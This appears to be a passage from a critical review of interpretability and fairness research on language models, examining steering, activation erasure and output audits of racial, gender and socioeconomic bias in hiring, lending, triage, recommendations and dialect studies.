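Profiles often worked as well as labels or better, but on the site about the English language, neither reduced the disparity between countries as much as removing random directions did. Profiles also lowered accuracy more than labels did. For country on the mathematics site, accuracy fell from 61.0% to 57.1% with profiles and to 60.9% with labels.

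The comparison in the table favours the profile method in one respect, because it removed 50 directions while the label method could remove at most five for country. Shao and colleagues argue that removing more directions is partly the reason for using profiles, since a profile contains many cues that a single label leaves out.

A profile can stand in for a label only if it is closely related to the attribute, and Shao and colleagues derive a lower limit on how much must carry over. In the simplest case, suppose the answers correlate with some aspect of the profiles at a, and that same aspect correlates with the attribute at b. The correlation between the answers and the attribute must then be at least:

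ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If a and b are both 0.9, this lower bound is 0.62. If both are 0.7, it is just below zero, so the answers may be unrelated to the attribute. A fairly good proxy can still lead to the wrong directions.

These results don't show that profiles and answers share a representation, because all the erased directions come from the answers and the profiles only help to choose them, as labels would. The classifier was also trained from scratch on the edited activations, so the experiment shows what a classifier can learn from them, but not what the language models would have used in a decision.

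### Locating layers by disabling them

Editing every layer at once can't show where race affects a decision. In an exploratory analysis, Karvonen and Marks applied sparse autoencoders about a quarter of the way through each model. Models seemed to become more biased under realistic prompts when more of the features that influenced their answers were related to race and gender. Karvonen and Marks drew no firm conclusion because they had few models and could have run the analysis in many ways.

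Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, tested layers of TabPFN by disabling them one at a time. TabPFN is a 12-layer transformer, but it makes predictions from tables of data and is not a language model. The two tasks were predicting urinary tract infections in young children and predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. Race was a column in both tables.

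For each person, they changed the race and measured how far the predicted probability moved. The average movement, C, is zero if race has no effect. They then set one layer's contribution to the residual stream to zero, measured C again, and calculated the share of the effect that had disappeared:

r = 1 − C(layer disabled) / C(full model)

Counting from zero, layer 10 had the highest share, at 1.6%, followed by layer 9 at 1.3%. Layers 0 and 11 had almost none, and the rest had between 0.1% and 0.4%. Anderson and colleagues chose layer 10 for their later experiments. But at least 98% of the effect of race remained whichever layer they disabled, and the shares add up to about 6% at most. The layers can therefore be ranked, but these results don't show that the effect is located in any one of them. Several layers may carry the same information, so that the others compensate when one is disabled.

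A high share would also have been ambiguous, because disabling a layer removes everything it contributes, and a model damaged enough to give everyone the same prediction would have a C of zero. Setting only the race direction to its midpoint, one layer at a time, would be a more specific test.

Anderson and colleagues built steering vectors from layer 10's activations and tested each one on both tasks. A vector from the infection data reduced C by 0.154 on that task and by 0.089 on the reoffending task, while accuracy fell by 5.5 and 4.3 points, respectively. A vector from the reoffending data raised C by 0.165 on its own task. C fell in seven of eight tests, which they interpret as evidence that the model represents race similarly in both tasks. However, they report no comparison with a random vector of the same length, and a large enough shift in almost any direction might make the predictions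 more alike and shrink the gap.

Those two vectors came from changing the race column alone. For two others, a language model also revised any columns it classified as affected by race, so the pairs could differ in proxies as well. These two vectors reduced C in all four of their tests, but by only 0.018 to 0.088. Accuracy fell significantly in just one test, by 2 points.

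## Adding a direction when outputs look fair

Karvonen and Marks erased a race direction from models whose decisions already differed by race. The opposite experiment is to add a race direction to a model that seems to treat all races alike and see whether its decisions change. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Jagdish Tripathy and Marcus Buckmann of the Bank of England did this with mortgage applications. They argue that a model can pass a test of its outputs even though race could still affect its decisions.

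### Equal approvals and a growing difference

Tripathy and Buckmann wrote 1,500 matched pairs of loan applications. The applications in each pair had the same income, loan amount, credit score, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a White-sounding name and the other a Black-sounding name. They asked Gemma-3-12B, an open model with 48 layers, to answer A to approve or B to deny. It approved 27.27% of applicants with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The name changed the decision in only 22 pairs, favouring the White name in 12 and the Black name in 10. The model's confidence, measured as the gap between its scores for A and B, didn't differ significantly by race either.

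At each layer, Tripathy and Buckmann calculated the difference in means between the two sets of names at the final token. The length of this difference grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. They conclude that the model amplifies a demographic signal through its layers and then suppresses it in the last one as a kind of fail-safe.

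The sparse autoencoders that found no race feature in these prompts had about 16,000 features each, which Tripathy and Buckmann suggest may be too few. The difference may also have been too small for them to detect, since at layers 24 and 46 it was about 1% as long as the activation.

### Multiplying the difference by 40

For the steering tests, they used 100 of the pairs. Gemma had approved 32 applicants with White names and 31 with Black names in these pairs. They multiplied the average difference by up to 40 and added the result at one layer at a time. The table shows the results for the four combinations they tried.

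| Applicants | Pushed towards | Change tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White names, approved | Black average | Approval to denial | Almost all changed at layers 18 to 24 |
| Black names, approved | White average | Approval to denial | Little effect |
| White names, denied | Black average | Denial to approval | Little effect |
| Black names, denied | White average | Denial to approval | Little effect |

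The contrast between the two approved groups is the best evidence in the paper. Their finances were the same and the pushes were equally long, but only the push towards the Black average caused many denials. If any large disturbance made Gemma deny loans, both pushes should have done so. (The paper's text describes the test on approved Black-named applicants as starting from denials, but its design starts from approvals.)

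The failure to turn denials into approvals is harder to interpret. Gemma denied nearly three quarters of applicants, and many of those denied had low credit scores that probably put them far from approval. Adding a direction strongly enough to turn a borderline approval into a denial might leave their denials unchanged, whatever the model associates with race. Comparing only applicants for whom the model's scores for A and B were equally close would remove this problem.

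Gemma's pattern also didn't hold in other models. Qwen2.5-14B showed no gap in approvals either, but steering affected it in the later layers and mostly changed its decisions about applicants with Black names. Llama-3.1-8B gave no reliable result. At the layers where steering had an effect, the answers A and B together received less than half of the model's probability, which suggests that the steered model was no longer answering the question. The decisions alone would not have shown this, because the experiment blocked every answer except A and B.

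A multiplier of 40 is also far larger than the effect of changing the name on an application, which adds the average difference about once and almost never changed Gemma's decision. Multiplying the difference by 40 produces a vector about 40% as long as the activation at layer 24. The experiment therefore shows that a greatly enlarged difference can cause denials, but not that the difference at its normal size affects who gets a loan.

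### Does the signal grow, or only the activations?

The growth from 0 to 1,200 is weaker evidence of amplification than it looks, because activations get longer with depth whatever the prompt is about. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) measured an average length of about 3,300 at layer 12 of a 46-layer Gemma model, 19,400 at layer 31 and 42,900 at the last layer. Tripathy and Buckmann's own figures suggest that this lengthening explains much of their result, since the difference appears to have been about 1% of the activation's length at both layer 24 and layer 46.

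The share is also the more relevant measure, because each layer normalises an activation before processing it. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that this makes the layer's output depend far more on the activation's direction than on its length. Tripathy and Buckmann calculate a normalised difference, but their claim about amplification relies on the raw difference.

The collapse in the last layer may come from the software. The study ran Gemma through Hugging Face's Transformers library, and *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) notes that for Llama and Qwen2 models, the library normalises the last layer's activations before returning them. If it does the same for Gemma-3, the drop from 1,200 to 8 could reflect a change of scale. The cosine between the two versions of an application supports this explanation. It was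 close to 1 throughout the model but dipped in the last layer, so the versions moved slightly further apart in direction, whereas a fail-safe should have brought them together.

The same problem of scale affects Tripathy and Buckmann's cross-layer steering experiment. Gemma's late layers had large differences but barely responded to steering, so the researchers took the difference from layer 46 and added it at layer 24. This turned all 32 approvals into denials with a multiplier of 10, whereas layer 24's own difference needed a multiplier of 40 to change almost all of them. They took this as evidence that the later layers had amplified a signal relevant to the decision.

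But the paper's formula doesn't adjust for the length of the vector. If layer 46's difference is four times as long as layer 24's, ten copies of layer 46's are as long as forty copies of layer 24's. Each difference is about 1% of its own layer's activation, so this only requires activations to grow fourfold between the two layers, which is plausible given the figures from the other Gemma model. The result may therefore not be evidence about whether the later signal is stronger. It does suggest that the late difference still points in a direction that affects decisions in the middle of the model, though a random vector of the same length might also have affected them.

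*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids this problem by scaling each added vector to the length of the activation, much as Scherbakov and colleagues did. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) does something similar and also requires that the direction for a contrasting concept have the opposite effect and that random directions have no effect. The mortgage study used raw multipliers and reports no tests with random directions. Reversing its vector didn't reverse the decisions, which Tripathy and Buckmann treat as a finding about bias.

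### The within-race placebo

To test whether any change of name would produce these results, they repeated the analysis with placebo pairs, in which both names were White-sounding or both were Black-sounding. The average difference was much smaller, even as a share of the activation's length, and adding it caused far fewer denials. So the original result depends on some consistent difference between the two lists of names.

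That difference doesn't have to be race. If both names in a placebo pair come at random from the same list of 15, most of the differences cancel, because some pairs replace one name with another and other pairs do the reverse. Any two lists that differ consistently would avoid this cancellation, such as working-class and upper-class names, or rare and common ones. The placebo vector was also shorter, so multiplying it by the same number gave a weaker push, and the paper describes no adjustment for this. A stricter placebo would use the difference between two lists of White names from different social classes, scaled to the length of the original vector.

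The study also signaled race only through names, so it can't show whether "Race: Black" would move Gemma's activations in the same direction, or whether the name vector would change decisions about applicants whose race the prompt states.

### Why a hidden difference might matter

Tripathy and Buckmann argue that regulators should ask AI companies to show that adding such vectors doesn't systematically change decisions. They also found that Gemma could stop treating applicants equally when its instructions or weights changed. This finding is a better reason for concern than the steering result, because those changes could happen to a model in use.

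A model that can tell "Lakisha" from "Emily" must represent the two names differently, so an internal difference between them is not by itself a sign of unfairness. Tripathy and Buckmann accept that the information may have legitimate uses. It would be more worrying if the name changed the model's representation of something the decision should depend on, such as an applicant's competence.

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) extracted an expertise direction by comparing expert statements, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", with statements from novices. None of the statements mentioned race or gender. Adding this direction while Gemma-2-2B screened 111 CVs raised its hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 24.8%. Expertise scores differed between candidates whose names suggested different races and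 genders, but hiring rates did not differ significantly.

These two findings are compatible if the differences between groups are small compared with the vector that Fuentes and Mueller added. In some models, the expertise score also does not reliably predict the decision. In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often had higher scores than accepted ones.

In another test, users asked work-related questions and stated their race, gender or income. Gemma-2-2B's expertise scores were higher for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma-2-9B's were high for Black, Hispanic and low-income users. The reading level of the answers varied with income but hardly at all with race or gender. The racial differences in the scores may not be reliable. According to the chart's caption, the differences by gender and race weren't significant, but it is unclear whether this refers to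 the scores, the reading levels or both.

### An audit with a race vector built from dialect

In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) turned steering into a general audit and set its strength more carefully. They used their earlier weighted method to extract a race vector from sentences in African American Language and White Mainstream English. They then applied the vector to each test prompt with the same steering formula as before, varying λ from −1 (White) to 1 (Black). The audit score is the slope of a line fitted to the results, or the average change in the output when λ rises by 1.

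They set the vector's length using two ranges measured on a separate set of texts:

k = (range of concept scores) / (range of s)

Here s is the disparity score from the earlier method, the gap between the probabilities of words for the two groups. Both ranges leave out the most extreme texts. Suppose the concept scores run from −6 to 6 and s runs from −0.8 to 0.8. Then k is 12 / 1.6 = 7.5, and a λ of 1 gives an activation a concept score of 7.5, which is only slightly beyond what ordinary texts produce. This change is much more realistic than adding 40 times an average difference, although Cyberey and colleagues acknowledge that the texts used to set its size may not resemble the prompts in a real audit.

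In one of the four tasks, the model decided whether to convict a defendant with only a sentence the defendant had said as evidence. The table compares steering with two ordinary audits, one changing the dialect of the sentence and the other stating the defendant's race. Positive numbers mean a higher conviction rate for Black defendants, in percentage points. The second vector came from texts that people wrote as themselves or while posing as someone of another race.

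| Model | Dialect changed | Race stated | Dialect vector | Identity vector | Cosine of the two vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 0.84 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 0.70 |
| Saul-7B | 2.9 | −14.7 | 19.7 | 4.6 | 0.58 |

The most striking result came from Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts. Changing the dialect raised convictions by 2.9 points, but steering with the dialect vector raised them by 19.7. Cyberey and colleagues conclude that the model depends on race in a way that changing the input does not reveal. The size of this dependence is uncertain, however, because steering with the identity vector, which came from a different layer, raised convictions by only 4.6 points.

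The column for stated race is a problem for any claim that the vector captures race in general. Telling the models that a defendant was Black made all four convict less often, while steering them towards "Black" made all four convict more often. The steering direction was extracted from dialect, yet in three of the models it also had the opposite effect to the dialect itself. Cyberey and colleagues use the disagreement between the two ordinary audits to argue that such audits are unreliable.

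One possible explanation is that an explicit mention of race in a criminal case makes the models more lenient through some other part of the activation. Another is that the vector follows the model's predictions of race, which often disagreed with the dialect labels. Neither explanation supports treating dialect and stated race as interchangeable.

The cosines are more encouraging, since all four are far above chance. But as with the earlier dialect vector, the two vectors may be similar partly because both prepare the model to write a word for a race, which it doesn't need to do to give a verdict.

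The best support for the audit comes from its test of gender in credit ratings. When Llama-3.1-8B rated 1,000 German loan applicants, stating that an applicant was a woman rather than a man lowered the predicted chance of bad credit by only 0.7 points. Steering gave a gap of 5.1 points in the same direction. When Cyberey and colleagues replaced the gender field with first names that US records list for only one sex, the gap was 4.3 points, close to the steering result. In a finance model based on Llama 3, stating gender gave a gap in the opposite direction to steering, while names gave a gap in the same direction as steering.

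Here the hidden dependence did show up in ordinary outputs once the auditors tried a suitable proxy. The match is imperfect, though, because Llama's gap shrank to 1.3 points when the test included every name that is at least 90% male or female. A name that is 95% female is still a strong sign of gender, so names recorded for only one sex may differ from the others in some other way, such as being rarer.

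Steering also had little effect on how Llama and the other models used the rest of the loan application. Cyberey and colleagues calculated the share of variation in the predictions explained by each of the most influential variables, such as credit history. Steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, while adding names changed them by up to 0.07. This is evidence that the gender vector didn't disrupt the task as a whole, though a random vector might also have changed the shares this little.

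A steering audit can also miss bias. In university admissions, stating race gave Black applicants a 3.2-point advantage in Qwen2.5-7B, but steering with the dialect vector produced an advantage of only 0.9 points. In Ministral-8B, stating race gave them a 2.0-point advantage, while steering produced a 1.3-point disadvantage. A low steering score therefore doesn't rule out that the model responds to another cue for the same attribute.

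### Hidden and visible changes in recommendations

If internal differences were a good guide to unfair treatment, the users for whom a model's activations change most should also see the largest changes in their results. *Fair on the Surface?* (Lu, Fayyazi et al., 2026) tested this with FairGap, a benchmark for models that recommend books, films and games. Each matched pair describes the same tastes but directly states a different gender, age or race, so the benchmark contains no proxies.

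The hidden shift is one minus the cosine similarity between the two activations at the end of the prompt, averaged over four depths, with more weight on those where a probe could best detect the attribute. The output shift compares two lists of ten recommendations, with the most weight on the top places, and is 0 when the lists are identical. Across 54 combinations of model, attribute and item type, the correlation between the two shifts ranged from −0.15 to 0.38 and exceeded 0.22 in only ten.

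This correlation depends on where in the prompt the researchers read the activation. For gender and films in Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.06 at the last token, 0.18 when the activation was averaged over the whole prompt, and −0.24 at the words stating the gender. So a weak correlation may partly reflect a poor choice of token.

Lu and colleagues emphasise cases in which the activations changed a lot but the recommendations stayed similar, which they call silent internal bias. Their main method for separating large changes from small ones rejects any division that leaves a category empty, so some cases always fall into this one. They also split each measure at its median, again for gender and films in Llama. This put 23.4% of users in the category, when two unrelated measures would put 25% there. Counting only the top quarter of each measure as large gave 18.4%, compared with 18.75% for unrelated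 measures. The size of the category therefore adds almost nothing to the finding that the correlation is weak.

They also removed the gender direction from five layers by projection. The hidden shift fell in all three cases they measured, but the recommendations for men and women became less alike:

| Model and items | Hidden shift | Output shift |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, books | 0.0032 → 0.0019 | 0.381 → 0.588 |
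| Qwen2.5-7B, films | 0.0068 → 0.0009 | 0.400 → 0.499 |
| Qwen3-32B, films | 0.0011 → 0.0001 | 0.359 → 0.764 |

Lu and colleagues recommend rewording the prompt instead, but the evidence for this is weak. In their comparison of the two approaches, the figures for rewording in these three cases are all 5% below the original output shift, the same reduction they assume when estimating results for cases they didn't measure.

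The rise in output shift doesn't necessarily contradict Karvonen and Marks, who reduced racial gaps in hiring by editing activations, because the two studies measure different things. A gap in hiring rates averages over many applicants, so random changes to individual decisions tend to cancel out. Output shift counts every change to a list, and a model that writes ten titles one after another can produce a very different list after a single word changes. Removing the gender direction may have made the recommendations less stable. Lu and colleagues could check this by changing an irrelevant detail, such as whether the user is left-handed, and seeing whether removing the gender direction makes those lists diverge too.

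## Comparing how models respond to stated and implied attributes

Most comparisons of stated and implied attributes use only a model's outputs. Outsiders usually have no other option with commercial models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, because reading activations requires access to a model's internals. Output comparisons can show that a cue changes a decision, but they reveal much less about how.

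Suppose that stating that an applicant is Black shifts a lending model's activation by (2, 0), a name that implies the same shifts it by (0, 2), and the approval score falls by the sum of the shift's two coordinates. Both cues lower the score by 2, although they shift the activation in perpendicular directions. Now suppose that both cues shift the activation by (2, 0), but a later layer detects the word "Black" and adds 2 back to the score. Only the name then lowers the score, although both cues produced the same shift. Comparing the cues' effects on the score therefore doesn't show whether the model represents stated and implied race in the same way.

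Different cues for the same attribute often have very different effects. Across 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice, Tonneau and colleagues measured how much each cue changed a model's answers compared with no cue. The changes had an average correlation of about 0.66 when two different kinds of cue signalled the same race, and about 0.98 when one kind of cue signalled different races. Some of that higher correlation presumably comes from the format, since two notes giving a user's name are identical apart from the name. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, one cue favoured Black users while another favoured White users, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap.

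These results rule out the simplest account, in which a model converts every cue into the same representation of "Black" or "White" and responds only to that. A model could still have a shared representation, with each cue also affecting its answers in other ways. For example, dialect lowers a prompt's reading level, which predicted the answers in all nine combinations.

### One set of symptoms, twelve ZIP codes

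Wong (2026), in *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, ran a small comparison of model outputs, using a postcode as the proxy. Every patient described a constant headache for two weeks, blurred vision, morning nausea and spots. These symptoms can indicate raised pressure inside the skull, which needs urgent attention whoever the patient is. Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini each had to recommend the emergency room, a doctor's appointment or self-care.

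Some prompts stated the patient's circumstances, such as being uninsured, living in public housing or having private insurance through a job in finance. Wong ran each of these 30 times per model. Other prompts added only a ZIP code. The 12 ZIP codes formed six pairs of a richer and a poorer area, chosen by median household income in census data. Wong ran these prompts 150 times per ZIP code on Gemini and 80 on each of the other two models.

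When the prompt stated the patient's circumstances, Gemini recommended the emergency room for 23% of patients from "one of the nicer postcodes" and 73% of those in public housing. Claude recommended it for 63% of privately insured patients and all uninsured ones. GPT's rates ranged from 87% to 100%. The patient's circumstances changed Gemini's recommendations but barely affected its ratings of symptom severity, which stayed between 7.8 and 8.0 out of 10.

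Gemini also responded to the ZIP code alone:

| Pair | Income, richer area | Income, poorer area | Emergency referrals, richer | Emergency referrals, poorer | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | $158,677 | $24,086 | 60.7% | 76.7% | 16.0 |
| Washington, D.C. | $140,996 | $58,296 | 63.3% | 76.0% | 12.7 |
| Bay Area | $242,006 | $52,049 | 58.0% | 70.7% | 12.7 |
| Houston | $229,267 | $39,211 | 58.0% | 68.0% | 10.0 |
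| Philadelphia | $99,644 | $31,034 | 72.0% | 82.0% | 10.0 |
| Chicago | $125,675 | $34,030 | 70.0% | 77.3% | 7.3 |

The overall gap was 11.4 points. It was −0.1 points for Claude and 2.0 for GPT, and GPT's gap went in the expected direction in only two of the six pairs. Wong concludes that all three models act on a stated socioeconomic status, but only Gemini acts on one it has to infer.

The contrast is less clear than it looks, because Claude and GPT seem to have recommended the emergency room in nearly every answer to the ZIP prompts, so a poor ZIP code could hardly have raised their referral rates. Wong doesn't give the overall rates for these prompts, but they can be estimated from the significance tests. With about 480 answers on each side, Claude's gap of 0.1 points can produce the reported p-value of 0.31 only if nearly every answer was the same. Given Claude's other results, that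 answer was almost certainly the emergency room. The same calculation puts GPT's rate at about 98%. Claude's result is still informative, because a rich ZIP code could have lowered its rate, as private insurance did.

The evidence that GPT responds even to a stated status is weak. Its 13-point spread amounts to four answers out of 30. Its lowest rate was for patients who worked two jobs without insurance, and its highest was for patients who were simply uninsured, so the spread isn't a difference between rich and poor. Wong treats the result as only suggestive.

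Wong also considered whether Gemini was recognising famous ZIP codes rather than responding to income. The poorer ZIP codes in Houston, Philadelphia and Chicago aren't nationally known, yet all three pairs showed a gap, which is decent evidence that fame isn't the whole explanation. But Wong's claim that the effect was equally strong in lesser-known places goes too far, since those three pairs had the smallest gaps, averaging 9.1 points compared with 13.8 for the others. With 150 answers per ZIP code, that difference could be noise. Wong didn't control for an area's racial composition, so the model may have been responding partly to race.

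None of Gemini's 2,100 answers to prompts with a ZIP code mentioned income, cost or location. Wong suggests that the model treats poorer patients as likely to have trouble getting a follow-up appointment, but this is a guess from the direction of the gap. An instruction to ignore occupation, insurance and address cut the ZIP gap to 5.8 points, though it widened the gap in the Bay Area. The same instruction eliminated Claude's 37-point spread between stated circumstances.

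Gemini recommended the emergency room more often for poorer patients with both kinds of cue. This could happen if both cues activated a single representation of poverty, or if they activated two separate representations with similar effects. Claude may well represent the South Bronx as poor without using this in its recommendation.

### Stated race and dialect before 2025

A stated attribute and a proxy can also have opposite effects. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, found this in 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. Each model read tweets in African American English or Standard American English, and the researchers measured how likely it was to describe the writer as, for example, "lazy" or "intelligent".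 In one version, the Standard American English tweets were translations of 2,019 African American English tweets, so the meaning stayed the same.

The models associated African American English with adjectives more negative than those in any survey of Americans' stereotypes about African Americans, including one from 1933. Yet when the prompt named African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, models convicted 68.7% of the time when those words were in African American English and 62.1% when they were in standard English. For defendants guilty of murder, models chose the death sentence 27.7% of the time for speakers of African American English and 22.8% for speakers of standard English. Models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs.

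Training on human feedback widened the gap between how models responded to stated and implied race. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives for African Americans rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which had this training. For the dialect, the change from −1.15 to −1.03 wasn't significant. Larger models also showed less prejudice towards the named group but more towards the dialect.

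One explanation is that these models represented dialect and race separately. Another is that both cues activated the same stereotypes, but training had taught the models to suppress those stereotypes when the text named a racial group. Hofmann and colleagues describe racism hidden beneath the surface, which suggests the second explanation, but their experiments compare outputs, so they can't distinguish between the two. The researchers did find that the models' responses to random errors and to other dialects, such as Appalachian English, couldn't fully explain the prejudice.

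### Later comparisons of labels and hints

More recent models are still prejudiced against dialects, but several studies have found more bias when the dialect is named than when the model only sees text written in it. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) described two writers to ten models, using either labels, such as "writes in Alemannic German dialect", or passages of the writers' text. They then had the models make choices such as which writer to send to a stall hiring psychiatrists and which to one hiring farmworkers. The results for labels and text differed significantly in 52 of 60 comparisons, and the label produced more bias in 88% of those 52.

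Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, reused the 2,019 pairs of tweets. Three newer models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The bias was larger when a model rated both versions of a tweet together rather than separately, and DeepSeek-V3's average effect grew by about half. Naming the dialects further increased the side-by-side bias in DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model. When the models rated the tweets separately, naming the dialect slightly reduced the bias in DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B.

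The results in both papers conflict less with Hofmann and colleagues' finding than the papers claim, because the papers named a dialect, while Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group. A model trained not to insult African Americans may have had no comparable training about people who write in Bavarian.

Hinting at a person's social group tends to produce more bias than naming it. In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models questions that the text didn't contain enough information to answer, such as which of two people has trouble remembering things. The text either stated that one person was old and the other young, or mentioned that one had wrinkles and the other smooth skin. The eight open models averaged 0.05 with stated groups and 0.31 with hints, on a scale from 0 (no stereotyping) to 1 (complete stereotyping). The three commercial models scored 0.10 or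 less with hints.

The gap was especially large for socioeconomic status, where the score rose from 0.03 to 0.43. But one of the hints for poverty was that the person "is homeless", which comes close to stating it, so indirectness alone can't explain the difference. The benchmark doesn't cover race, because human raters didn't agree strongly enough on any of the proposed hints. In one of the benchmark's examples, Llama-3.1-8B treated the name Mohammed like the stated label "Muslim", refusing to stereotype the person in both cases, but it did stereotype someone who prays five times a day.

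Vedula and colleagues suspect that labels, unlike hints, trigger safeguards. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, offer a similar explanation for their results with Gemma-3-12B. The model failed to complete more requests when users said they were Black than when they said they were White, but had few failures when users wrote in dialect. The link to safeguards is doubtful here because most of the failures were requests for more information, not refusals on safety grounds, and failures were about as rare in standard English with no stated identity as in African American English.

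### Race awareness in aligned models

To look for the missing trigger inside a model, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared Llama 3 models before and after alignment, the training that makes a model helpful and discourages harmful answers. Their 9,232 prompts came in matched explicit and implicit versions. For example, an explicit prompt asked how strongly the model agreed that "black" is related to a revolver and "white" to a wallet. The implicit version gave the model the same words and asked it to pair them.

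The table shows how often Llama 3 70B linked "black" with guilt, weapons or negative words. An unbiased model would score close to 0% on the explicit prompts and 50% on the implicit ones, where it has to assign the negative word to one group or the other.

| Prompt | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Alignment nearly eliminated the model's explicit bias but greatly increased the bias in its word pairings. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced "black" and "white", the aligned model's score fell to 38.5%. When the prompt indicated that the words were colours, the score was 93.6%, almost the same as without that information. This suggests that the aligned model treated "black" as a colour.

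To check, Sun and colleagues used activation patching on the smaller Llama 3 8B. They took the activation at "black" or "white" from an implicit prompt and inserted it in a question asking whether a hidden word refers to race or colour. The race-blind score is the change in the probability of one answer minus the change in the other, averaged over all the layers:

score = ΔP(color) − ΔP(race)

A positive score means the activation pushes the answer towards colour. The aligned model scored 0.188 for the ambiguous words, 0.189 when the prompt indicated colour and −0.345 for names. Before alignment, all three scores were between −0.04 and −0.02. When asked to describe its own activations, the aligned model also gave 74.4% fewer race-related descriptions than the unaligned one.

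Sun and colleagues propose that safeguards activate only when a model represents race. If it represents "black" as a colour, the safeguards would not stop it from pairing the word with "guilty".

They tested this by making the model more aware of race. In one experiment, they replaced the activations at "black" and "white" with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white", which cut the 8B model's implicit bias from 97.3% to 71.2%. Replacing activations in layers 5 to 14 worked well, while replacing them after layer 18 had little or no effect. This is what one would expect if safeguards depend on the model recognizing race, since that information has to be present before the layers that respond to it.

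Next they fine-tuned the model on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" referred to race. Fine-tuning only layers 1 to 20 lowered the bias to 42.3%, and fine-tuning only layers 21 to 32 lowered it to 58.7%. The two results are almost equally far from the unbiased 50%, though Sun and colleagues take them as further evidence for early layers. The early-layer version had fewer side effects. In tests of explicit bias, it failed to give a clear answer 3.7% of the time, compared with 17.4% for the late-layer version.

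The fine-tuning is also weaker evidence about representation than the swapped activations, because the training answers could teach a model to be careful about racial stereotypes as well as to read "black" as a race. One answer, for example, explained that Black and White employees often experience workplace ethics policies differently because of bias.

Another problem is that the aligned 8B model gave biased answers to 61.1% of the explicit prompts, compared with 8.1% for the 70B model. If representing race were enough to trigger a safeguard, the 8B model should have done much better on these prompts, which were clearly about race. Fine-tuning its early layers reduced the rate from 61.1% to 11.5%, which again suggests that the training taught more than the meaning of a word.

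The study also provides less evidence about proxies than its title might suggest. The word "black", though ambiguous here, is an explicit cue rather than a proxy. Names did lead the model to answer "race", but the only other option was "color", which would be an odd description of DeShawn or Jake. So the result doesn't establish that names and stated race share a direction.

Sun and colleagues' remedy strengthens the model's representation of race, whereas Karvonen and Marks erased it to close racial gaps in hiring. Both remedies can work if the hiring models used race when they shouldn't have and the word-pairing model failed to detect that race was relevant. Either could backfire on the other task. For example, strengthening the representation of race in a hiring model might widen its preference for one group. Nguyen and Tan's results give some reason to worry about this, since stating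 race sharply reduced Gemma's admission rate for White applicants.

### Several implied identities at once

Yan and colleagues studied hints scattered through a conversation, such as slang or references to Kwanzaa or playground games, and avoided ambiguous words. GPT-4o wrote 50 matched sets of three conversations for each of nine identities covering race, gender and age. In each set, one conversation contained hints, one was neutral but covered the same topics, and one stated the identity. Every conversation ended with a request for five films. Five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered these requests.

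Yan and colleagues measured the internal shift at the last token of the request:

shift = ‖h(hints) − h(neutral)‖ / ‖h(request alone)‖

They averaged this over the layers where activation patching had shown that the hints affected the output. They then compared the average with two measures of how the recommendations changed: the distance between the films' plot descriptions and the share of films that fitted a stereotype of the group.

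Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations of all five models, but hints that the user was White had no significant effect on any of them, perhaps because the models already treat users as White by default. Tonneau and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2 predict "White" for nearly everyone who gives no cue. For Black users, the internal shift correlated with the change in plots at 0.49 to 0.82, depending on the model, and with the change in stereotyped films at 0.72 to 0.85. For White users, the correlation with plots never exceeded 0.34, which is expected because the recommendations barely changed.

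For conversations that hinted at two identities, such as a Black user who is also a woman, Yan and colleagues tested whether the internal shifts add up. They fitted the combined shift as a mixture of the shifts from the two identities separately:

v(both) ≈ αv(race) + βv(gender)

If the shifts added, α and β would both be 1. In Llama-3-8B, they averaged 0.84 and 0.80. The fit, defined as 1 minus the ratio of the unexplained part's length to the length of the whole, averaged 0.65 across all the models and pairs of identities. With only one of the two shifts, the fit averaged 0.44. So the models carried information from both sets of hints to the end of the conversation.

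The recommendations changed 28% to 38% less than the sum of the two separate changes. Yan and colleagues contrast this with the nearly additive shifts inside the model, but acknowledge that the two scales aren't directly comparable. A list of five films can change only to a limited extent, so some shortfall is likely regardless of what happens inside the model. Llama's internal shifts also fell short of full addition, with weights of 0.84 and 0.80.

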